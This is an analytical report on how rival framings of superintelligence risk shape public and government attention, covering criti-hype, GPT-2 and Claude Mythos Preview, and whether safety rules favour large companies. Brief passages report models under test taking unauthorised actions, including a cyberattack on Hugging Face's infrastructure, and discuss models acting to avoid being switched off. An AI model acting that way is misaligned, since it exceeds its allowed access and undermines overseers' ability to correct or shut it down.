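# How Strategic Framing of Superintelligence Risk Can Distort Public and Government Priorities

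## What framing is, who does it, and what would count as distortion

Strategic framing of superintelligence risk means describing the danger of very advanced AI in a way that serves the speaker, by choosing what to call the problem, whom to blame and what to propose. Nearly everyone in the debate accuses someone else of it. Critics of the AI industry say that companies advertise their products by warning about them, while safety campaigners say that companies and officials play down the danger to prevent regulation. Voters, donors and legislators act on these descriptions, so a misleading one can misdirect their attention and money.

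Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under lasting machine control. People disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is to cause such an outcome. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that AI companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and that enlarging today's language models will not get them there.

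### Framing

Communication researchers mostly use a more exact definition of "framing" than the everyday sense, which is close to "spin". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, put this definition together from work scattered across several disciplines. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. People can use framing to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. Entman's example was American coverage of foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and endorsed US support for the other side.

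Entman showed the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people for certain, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A. In their next experiment, Kahneman and Tversky described the same options by the number of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while under D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, even though it was the same option as A and both descriptions were true.

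In public debate, people hear rival descriptions and bring their own convictions, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Still, he cited polling in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A politician could have claimed majority support for either policy.

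### One resignation, three accounts

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on social media that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within days. Coxon's account is the most direct of the three compared here: the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and they build it anyway. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he blamed a race in which Anthropic's staff think no rival would act as responsibly as they would. The natural remedy on this account is to slow down, and more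 than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked in July for tools to do so.

The writer Richard Seymour described the wave of insiders' warnings quite differently in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that the problem is the extinction talk itself, which insiders engage in because it presents their work as supremely important and worthy of unprecedented investment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a third account at a defence industry conference. According to *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, Yang Chen's (杨) report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Michael dismissed the worry as a fear of data centres and of change, and trusted free markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with government to limit any harm.

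| | Coxon | Seymour in Jacobin | Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI that could kill everyone | Extinction talk that hides damage AI already does | Public fear of AI |
| Cause | A race between companies | The companies' appetite for investment | Fear of data centres and change |
| Moral judgement | The companies are acting irresponsibly | The warnings are self-serving | The alarm is a "doom loop" |
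| Remedy | Slow development, as the July letter asked | Attend to present damage (implied) | Markets, cooperation, contact with government |

The three men could agree on every fact of the resignation and still disagree about what it was an example of. Readers who accept Coxon's definition of the problem will look for ways to restrain the companies, those who accept Seymour's will discount the next warning, and those who accept Michael's will have no reason to want a new law. Each account's omissions matter as much. An account that treats fear as the problem has no obvious place for the incidents Nolan described, in which models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* started from incidents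 already on record and asked for tighter oversight without panic, a position that fits none of the three accounts.

Journalists also chose what to emphasize, as two accurate headlines show. The headline of Constantin's article included both the researchers' support for the warning and the Pentagon's rejection of it. Claims Journal's headline, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), included only the rejection.

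### Why prominence matters

A frame can work only on people who are paying attention to the subject. Agenda-setting research studies how a subject gets that attention. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and then measured the coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that supplied nearly all the town's political news. The correlation between the emphasis of major stories and the voters' priorities was 0.967, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

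That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on a handful of issues in one town and editors may have been following their readers' worries. McCombs and Shaw themselves said that correlations did not prove the effect. But in a later review, McCombs found correlations of 0.5 or better in the vast majority of such comparisons. Researchers also widened their question from which issues are prominent to which attributes of an issue are. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) described this shift in *Agenda-Setting Research*, and it brought the field close to the study of framing.

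Prominence matters partly because attention is limited. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that public attention is a scarce resource, that newspapers and legislatures have a finite "carrying capacity", and that people who promote one problem compete with those who promote others. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), Zhu wrote that McCombs's field, agenda-setting research, had tacitly assumed the same, and traced the competition from interest groups through the media and the public to policymakers and budgets. Individual attention is the tightest limit, since even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they like, they name four or five at most on average.

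Zhu tested whether issues compete for public concern, using 48 weeks of polls and news about the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession of 1990–91. They did compete, but in some pairings attention to one issue drew people towards another. A gain for one issue is therefore usually, but not always, a loss for another, so only evidence can settle whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

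### Who gains from being believed

Five groups do most of the framing, and each would gain money, power, funding or standing if its account prevailed.

Companies that warn about superintelligence, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, could gain investors and customers by doing so. Alexander, who rejects the accusation that the warnings are self-serving, lists the motives cynics attribute to the companies: the warnings imply that a machine able to kill everyone can also do office work, they draw press coverage away from plagiarism and water use, and they may make the product seem safe only in the hands of a few big firms. Nolan reported in September 2026 that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at a reported target of more than $1 trillion.

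Other companies and investors oppose regulation. They gain if people believe the danger is small or already under control, because they can then release products without waiting for permission. David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears were "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would still hold companies accountable through product liability, which means lawsuits over harm instead of official approval beforehand.

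Safety campaigners stand to gain donations, jobs, access to officials and the laws they want. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the idea of superintelligence spread because philanthropists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, paid for research on it and encouraged sympathetic people to take government posts. The money is real, but O'Sullivan reads too much into it, because donors who sincerely expected a catastrophe would have paid for the same things.

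Critics who stress present harms (biased decisions, misinformation, job loss, surveillance) want many of the same things as people who warn of extinction, including attention and funding. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes people who devoted their careers to exposing such harms and struggled to get either. If the public came to see extinction warnings as marketing, some attention and funding might shift to these critics. They also have an audience to win. The subscription site Zeteo paired Marx's (2026) *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which argues that the greater threat is environmental, with an essay by the campaigner Nate Soares, who thinks the threat of extinction is real.

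Governments can gain from alarm, which justifies new agencies and powers, or from reassurance, which lets them buy and build AI without restraint. According to Yang, Michael had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, which broke down over the safeguards the company wanted on military uses of its tools. The two sides were in court, and the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Michael therefore had a reason to belittle a warning from an Anthropic researcher, although the researcher was also attacking Anthropic.

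People do not fit neatly into these lists of interests. Bristow and colleagues point out that the supposed camps of "ethics" and "safety" overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies. Sacks has been both an investor and a presidential adviser. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He could still gain in reputation, as can anyone who speaks in public.

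### Framing is not lying

Unlike a liar, someone who frames an issue may believe every word they say. A hypothetical researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 15% can honestly say either "AI could kill us all" or "AI will probably not kill us all". If she picks the first because it will get her a hearing in Congress, she is framing the issue strategically. She may also pick it without thinking, as Entman allowed that communicators can make framing judgements unconsciously.

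Much of the argument over motives infers too much from sincerity or from benefit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly confirmed that its staff "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. His statement is good evidence against lying, but it has little bearing on whether the company considers its own interests when deciding when and how to voice the belief. O'Sullivan calls the political work done by superintelligence narratives "very intentional", but his case rests largely on who benefits, and a person can benefit from a belief without having adopted it for that reason.

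### Measuring distortion

Distortion, as the term is used here, is a gap between the attention or resources an issue gets and what the evidence warrants, where the way people framed the issue caused the gap. A simple measure of the gap takes a set of issues and compares each one's actual share of attention, *a*, with its warranted share, *w*:

D = ½ × Σ |*a* − *w*|

D is half the sum of the differences between the attention each issue gets and the attention the evidence warrants, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative. The sum is halved because each point of excess attention on one issue is missing from another and would otherwise be counted twice. D is therefore the share of all attention that would have to move to match the evidence. It ranges from 0 when attention already matches the evidence to 100% when all of it goes to issues that warrant none.

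As a hypothetical example, suppose superintelligence gets 50% of the attention paid to AI when the evidence warrants 30%, present harms get 30% when it warrants 40%, and military uses get 20% when it warrants 30%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, which add up to 40. The distortion is half of that, 20%, because each misplaced point is counted twice, once as excess attention to superintelligence and once as attention missing from another topic.

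Suppose the actual shares stay the same, but a second hypothetical observer judges that the evidence warrants 70%, 20% and 10%. The differences are again 20, 10 and 10 percentage points, and the distortion is again 20%, but superintelligence now gets too little attention instead of too much. Neglecting a real danger therefore counts as much as exaggerating a doubtful one by the same amount. Nobody can calculate D without first judging the warranted shares, which are what the parties dispute.

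The formula has other limits. It compares shares, not totals, so if public interest in AI doubled, every issue could get far more attention while D stayed the same. Attention, money and legislation each need a separate calculation, since an issue can get heavy news coverage and almost no budget. D also measures the gap but not its cause. A war or a recession can pull attention away from AI's dangers even if nobody changes how they describe them, so a charge of distortion also needs evidence that a different description would have led people to divide their attention differently.

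## How warnings of catastrophe can promote the companies that issue them

People who accuse AI companies of advertising through fear argue that when a company says its product may be dangerous, listeners infer that it must be powerful. That impression, they say, attracts more investment, customers and skilled job applicants.

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies with record valuations need to sell record-breaking technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a threat of extinction. He did not think this made the warnings false.

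News organisations can exaggerate a company's warning. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Karl Bode described a week of headlines claiming that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. Anthropic had written that slowing down would probably be good if everyone could be made to do it, but that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Bode called the coverage free marketing for a company about to sell shares. Bristow and colleagues note that media companies also profit from frightening stories, and that academics and charities who discuss existential risk can unintentionally promote AI companies.

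Whether listeners take danger as a sign of power should depend on the kind of danger. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport imagined Ford publishing a glossy paper on the risk that its F-150 pickup trucks would burst into flames. He was attacking AI companies for this kind of publicity, which he calls "doom trolling", but their defenders can use the same example to argue that ordinary firms do not advertise this way, so perhaps AI companies are not advertising either.

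The comparison is limited because catching fire only makes a truck worse. A program that can break into any web browser is dangerous because it works, and a security team might pay a lot for it. A model that might escape its owner's control falls somewhere in between, since it would have to be very capable but would also disobey the customer. The sales pitch should therefore work best for warnings about what criminals could do with a model, and less well for warnings of extinction, which critics complain about most.

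### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. As Richard Seymour recalled in Jacobin, he defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was mainly complaining about outside critics, who took companies' boasts at face value and turned them into warnings of disaster. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's point that people who blamed Facebook advertising for Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory were supporting Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers want to buy persuasion.

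Writers soon applied the idea to companies' warnings. In 2023 Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that OpenAI had no reason to worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "fearsome power". By October 2026 Ioan Marc Jones, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, used "criti-hype" to mean the industry's own "hyperbolic self-criticism". Jones accuses companies of salesmanship, whereas Vinsel had accused critics of being gullible. Evidence that journalists repeat inflated claims does not show that a company made them in order to sell something.

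Coxon's resignation revived the argument in September 2026. In Zeteo, Paris Marx wrote that stories about "rogue" AI agents "escaping" attract the press and impress investors. Seymour accepted that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger believed what they said, but thought they had an exaggerated idea of what a language model is. In his view, a model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. Researchers speak of goals because it helps them predict what the model will do, he argued, and then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

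The danger does not depend on whether the models' goals are real, which makes Seymour's point less important. If a model acts as though it wants to avoid being switched off, its operators have a problem either way. Seymour concedes that describing these models as having goals predicts their behaviour well in a range of tests.

In his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objected less to the content of the warnings than to the authority of the people giving them. He wrote that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that interviewers assumed the people who build a technology must know best what it will do. He thought the companies had promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seemed to believe it. But one of his examples, Geoffrey Hinton, doesn't fit the commercial explanation well. Hinton, who won a Nobel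 prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, and he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable".

The day after publishing Seymour's piece, Jacobin ran a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips objected to the habit on the left of dismissing dangers as criti-hype and whistleblowers as "tech bros". The term criti-hype describes how a warning affects a company's image, and an accurate warning could have the same effect.

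### From whether to build it to who should

Newport argues that a company that truly expected its product to cause widespread harm would have to stop work at once and try to stop its rivals too. Companies usually answer that someone less careful would continue the work if they stopped. James O'Sullivan criticizes this answer as part of a "manufacture of inevitability".

His argument begins with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across almost all intellectual work. Forecasters have long put it five to 20 years away, which is close enough to justify enormous investment now and far enough off to delay being held to account. Executives then describe its arrival as inevitable, which hides the decisions and spending that would bring it about. Once people accept that someone will build AGI, they stop asking whether anyone should and ask only who can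 be trusted to do it. A company that has just warned of the danger can present itself as the obvious choice. Meanwhile, money and young researchers move from other kinds of AI to AGI, which makes AGI more likely to arrive as forecast.

Anthropic's remarks about a slowdown follow this pattern closely. The company first granted that a slower pace would probably be good, then returned to the question of who would be ahead. This concern is convenient for Anthropic, but it may still be correct. A company that stops cannot force its competitors to stop too, and O'Sullivan does not show that they would.

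A warning of catastrophe also doesn't have to include a claim of inevitability. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the campaigners Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so no company can use their argument to recommend itself. O'Sullivan's criticism applies to people who say both that the technology is deadly and that nothing can stop it.

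### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage for several paragraphs. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model and the training data. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. These were concerns about misuse by people, not about superintelligence or extinction. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

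The press was less tentative, with The Guardian reporting in a headline that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release". Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

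OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public. By then, withholding the full model was therefore keeping very little from would-be propagandists. There was still a real danger, since a research centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

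Abuse may have stayed rare during those nine months because OpenAI had overstated the danger, or because its caution had worked. The second explanation is less likely, because anyone could have abused the Brown students' copy of the model from August onwards and no wave of abuse followed. The warning was more accurate about the kind of misuse to expect. By May 2024, OpenAI had reported shutting down five covert influence operations that used its later models to write posts and articles.

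GPT-2 is an imperfect example of marketing because OpenAI had nothing to sell until 2020, when it opened its first commercial service with the next model, GPT-3. The company did gain a great deal of attention, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July 2019. But OpenAI had also set up a profit-making arm that March to raise money, and GPT-2 was impressive regardless of any warning about its dangers. We can't conclude from the timing alone that the warning contributed to the investment.

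### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI, withheld a model on a much larger scale. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic wrote that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

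Three of the flaws served as examples, all since repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The model had combined these flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

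Anthropic gave access to the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic published its warning on the same page as the prices they would pay after that, which were $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 for every million it produced.

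OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported his paraphrase, in which Anthropic had built a bomb, threatened to drop it on people and offered to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Altman was wrong about the money, because Anthropic was giving the $100 million away, though a free trial is also a common way to win customers. He was hardly a neutral judge of a competitor's product, and OpenAI had itself held back GPT-2.

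Other sceptics had less to gain. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. Any restricted release has this problem, because keeping a model from criminals also excludes most of the people who could test the company's claims. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to complaints that his own explanatory video had been too alarmist and said he was "50/50" on the question.

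Some outsiders did get access, including the British government's AI Security Institute. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model a "step up" from earlier ones and found the clearest improvement in simulated attacks with many stages. But the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, Tom Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit.

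In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provided a fuller check, reviewing all the public evidence the research group could find. It assessed Anthropic's claims about finding software flaws separately from the claims about exploiting them. Finding a flaw means noticing, for instance, that certain code could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that would corrupt the memory in a way useful to an attacker, such as letting them run their own programs.

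For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had reasonably concluded that the two models were equally capable, because several early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview and both models scored near the maximum on some of the older tests. On one of the British simulations, the finished version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

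The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but the organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE said even small, freely available models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples.

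Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a stricter test because its developers had already searched their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which could still save human experts a lot of time.

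Anthropic's claim about exploitation was largely right, but the company may have credited the model with discoveries that owed a good deal to money and effort. The label "criti-hype" implies that the claims are inflated, so it fits only the claim about discovery. Although Stenberg was sceptical, he later wrote that his project, curl, had joined Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software, which sent its first message in early November.

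By October 2026 Anthropic was offering approved professionals its strongest models for security work, in three tiers of access. These offers do not show that the danger it originally cited was a pretext for selling access, because Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class safely and at scale.

### Do warnings make money?

The last step in the argument, that impressing listeners brings companies money and staff, has the least evidence behind it. Bristow and colleagues list three supposed benefits but do not try to measure them: publicity that makes the technology look sophisticated, recruits who want important work, and investment from people who expect AI to become extremely powerful. O'Sullivan says that talk of superintelligence justifies "astronomical valuations" and explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. But he also mentions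 that Microsoft built OpenAI's models into many of its own products, which is an ordinary reason to invest.

Measuring the promotional effect of a warning requires separating it from the appeal of the product. Security teams that wanted Mythos Preview in April 2026 had just heard both that it was dangerous and that it had found a flaw human experts had missed for 27 years. Economists can sometimes isolate the effect of an announcement by comparing a company's share price that day with what the wider market's movement would predict, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time. An experiment could show investors or job applicants the same description of a company, with a warning added for half of them at random. Neither O'Sullivan nor Bristow and colleagues cite a comparison of this kind. The claim that warnings raise valuations, sales or hiring is therefore a plausible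 guess rather than a finding.

Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The ones he describes invite people to use AI to organise a book club or help with a eulogy. This is weak, indirect evidence that AI companies do not think fear sells subscriptions, since they would presumably use some of it in their advertising if they did. They may still think fear works on investors, who do not base large investments on television commercials.

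### What warnings cost

Warnings of catastrophe can also fail as promotion and hurt the companies that issue them. In the days after Coxon's resignation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the AI companies were "in full panic". They already knew that many people disliked AI and hated data centres, and now they feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused them of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Even the Republican Ted Cruz, normally among the loudest supporters of racing China, said that AI needed guardrails.

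Even so, a company could still gain by issuing warnings, partly because the costs and benefits may fall on different people. Suppose a warning brings one company $10 million in new business but leads to regulation that costs the industry $30 million, shared equally among five companies. That company pays $6 million of the cost and comes out $4 million ahead, while the industry loses $20 million overall. Each company could have a reason to keep issuing warnings even though all of them would be better off if none did. The sums would change if legislators singled out the company that gave the warning, or if the new rules hurt its smaller rivals more.

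Some of the hostility is more personal. According to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Altman asked the public for a calmer debate, and Platformer asked who had inflamed it in the first place. It is hard to believe that an executive would risk this for publicity, but Altman may not have foreseen the danger when he began giving warnings.

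Axios also offered an innocent explanation for why warnings from inside the industry sound so extreme. Employees work with new models weeks before the public does and see early results from the next generation months ahead, so they are often describing progress that nobody else can observe. Outsiders have to take their word for it, as most people did with Mythos Preview.

Using these warnings to recruit can also backfire. A company that presents its work as the most dangerous in the world, and itself as the one taking the danger seriously, will attract people who agree about the danger. Some of them will later decide the company is not careful enough, as Coxon did after about four months at Anthropic.

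## How safety warnings can lead to rules that favour large companies

A company whose warnings lead to regulation can benefit if the new rules hurt its rivals more. Critics of Anthropic say it deliberately frightens legislators into passing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. They call this regulatory capture, meaning steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By that definition, a rule that favours large companies is not capture if it benefits the public overall.

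### How a costly rule can be profitable

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because governments can keep out new competitors in ways that companies cannot. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a broader tactic they called "raising rivals' costs". A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors so much that they raise their prices or close.

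Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of following them is fixed. A developer has to write a safety plan and pay for outside tests whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose this work costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 25% for a company with $20 million.

The small company might well close, and the large one could then win its customers. If the large company keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs about $8.3 million of the small company's sales to earn back its $5 million. If a hundred small rivals closed and the large company won half of their combined $2 billion in sales, it would make $600 million in extra profit for the same $5 million.

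Now suppose the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The small companies pay nothing and stay open, so the large company spends its $5 million without gaining their customers. A company just above the line bears the heaviest burden, about 1% of its revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year instead, the exemption would protect the small companies just as well, but the company just above the line would pay 10% of its revenue and the largest only 0.1%.

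Legislators need a better reason to vote for a rule than that it makes a big company richer. In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules pass, using the example of American states that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists sincerely supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the bans, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to help. The two groups did not need to conspire or even meet.

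In the AI version of Yandle's story, safety campaigners are the Baptists and large AI companies are the bootleggers. Anthropic's critics cast it as both, because it warns about the dangers of AI and also sells AI. The story explains how a sincere warning could lead to a rule that benefits large AI companies, but we need to look at the rules and who pays for them to find out whether this has happened.

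### Which companies the rules cover

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish some information about it on release and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a full safety framework. Smaller companies are not completely exempt, but few start-ups can afford to train a model with that many calculations.

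New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. In Congress, a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, went further to protect start-ups. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft added a revenue test even for the lower tier of developers, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* gives that threshold as $50 million.

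Anthropic has supported exemptions of this kind since before SB 53 passed. It suggested its own cut-offs in July 2025, as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reported. When it later endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for sparing start-ups and smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens". It suggested new cut-offs in June 2026 in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026).

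| Law or proposal | Model covered | Company covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | Frontier models | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending |
| SB 53, full duties | More than 10²⁶ calculations | More than $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Great American AI Act, House draft | Frontier models | More than $50 million in revenue for the lower tier, $500 million for the upper |
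| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ calculations | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in research spending |

Within a year, Anthropic raised its suggested revenue cut-off from about $100 million to $500 million, which would exempt more of its competitors. A company that wanted to burden start-ups with paperwork would have lowered it. The framework also covers some challengers through their research spending, since a new laboratory with no revenue falls under it if it spends more than $1 billion a year on research. But if compliance cost $5 million, it would take at most 0.5% of that laboratory's research budget.

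The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objects that state AI bills burden small companies. Its paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* mentions proposals in California and New York and objects to costs "even for small developers with no ties to those states". This may be true of some state bills, but it does not describe SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act well. The firm invests in AI start-ups, and Wei and colleagues cite it among the companies whose complaints about regulatory capture seem to serve their own interests.

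Exempting small companies from rules does not protect them from the rules' indirect effects. Many start-ups build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some of the companies that publish these models are large enough for the rules to cover. Under Anthropic's June framework, a government agency could in extreme cases require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A developer cannot restrict access to copies that people have already downloaded, so a cautious company might stop publishing its models. Start-ups would then have fewer free models to build on.

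### What policy experts saw

Researchers have rarely studied capture in AI policy directly, partly because most lobbying happens in private. Wei and colleagues tried to overcome this with 17 anonymous interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States but also in Britain and the European Union. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

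In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, aimed here at officials instead of voters. In 13, they mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners. Ten interviews included influence through academia, where researchers depend on companies for money and computing power, and nine included the selective release or withholding of information. Experts described officials deferring to the status of technology executives and engineers in seven interviews, and influence through the media in seven. They mentioned donations and gifts in only four.

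Framing is mostly a form of agenda-setting, and the experts gave examples of framing that discouraged regulation and framing that shaped it. Some companies told officials that regulation would lose America its race with China. Others published their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which one think-tank expert thought "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue over technical details, where legislators felt as outmatched as they would debating military strategy with generals.

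The experts worried mainly that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three of the interviews mentioned companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those three experts doubted it. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to do this because they had not succeeded in commercialising their products. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. This argument is stronger, because a start-up that cannot afford the computing power cannot compete at the frontier, whatever the rules are.

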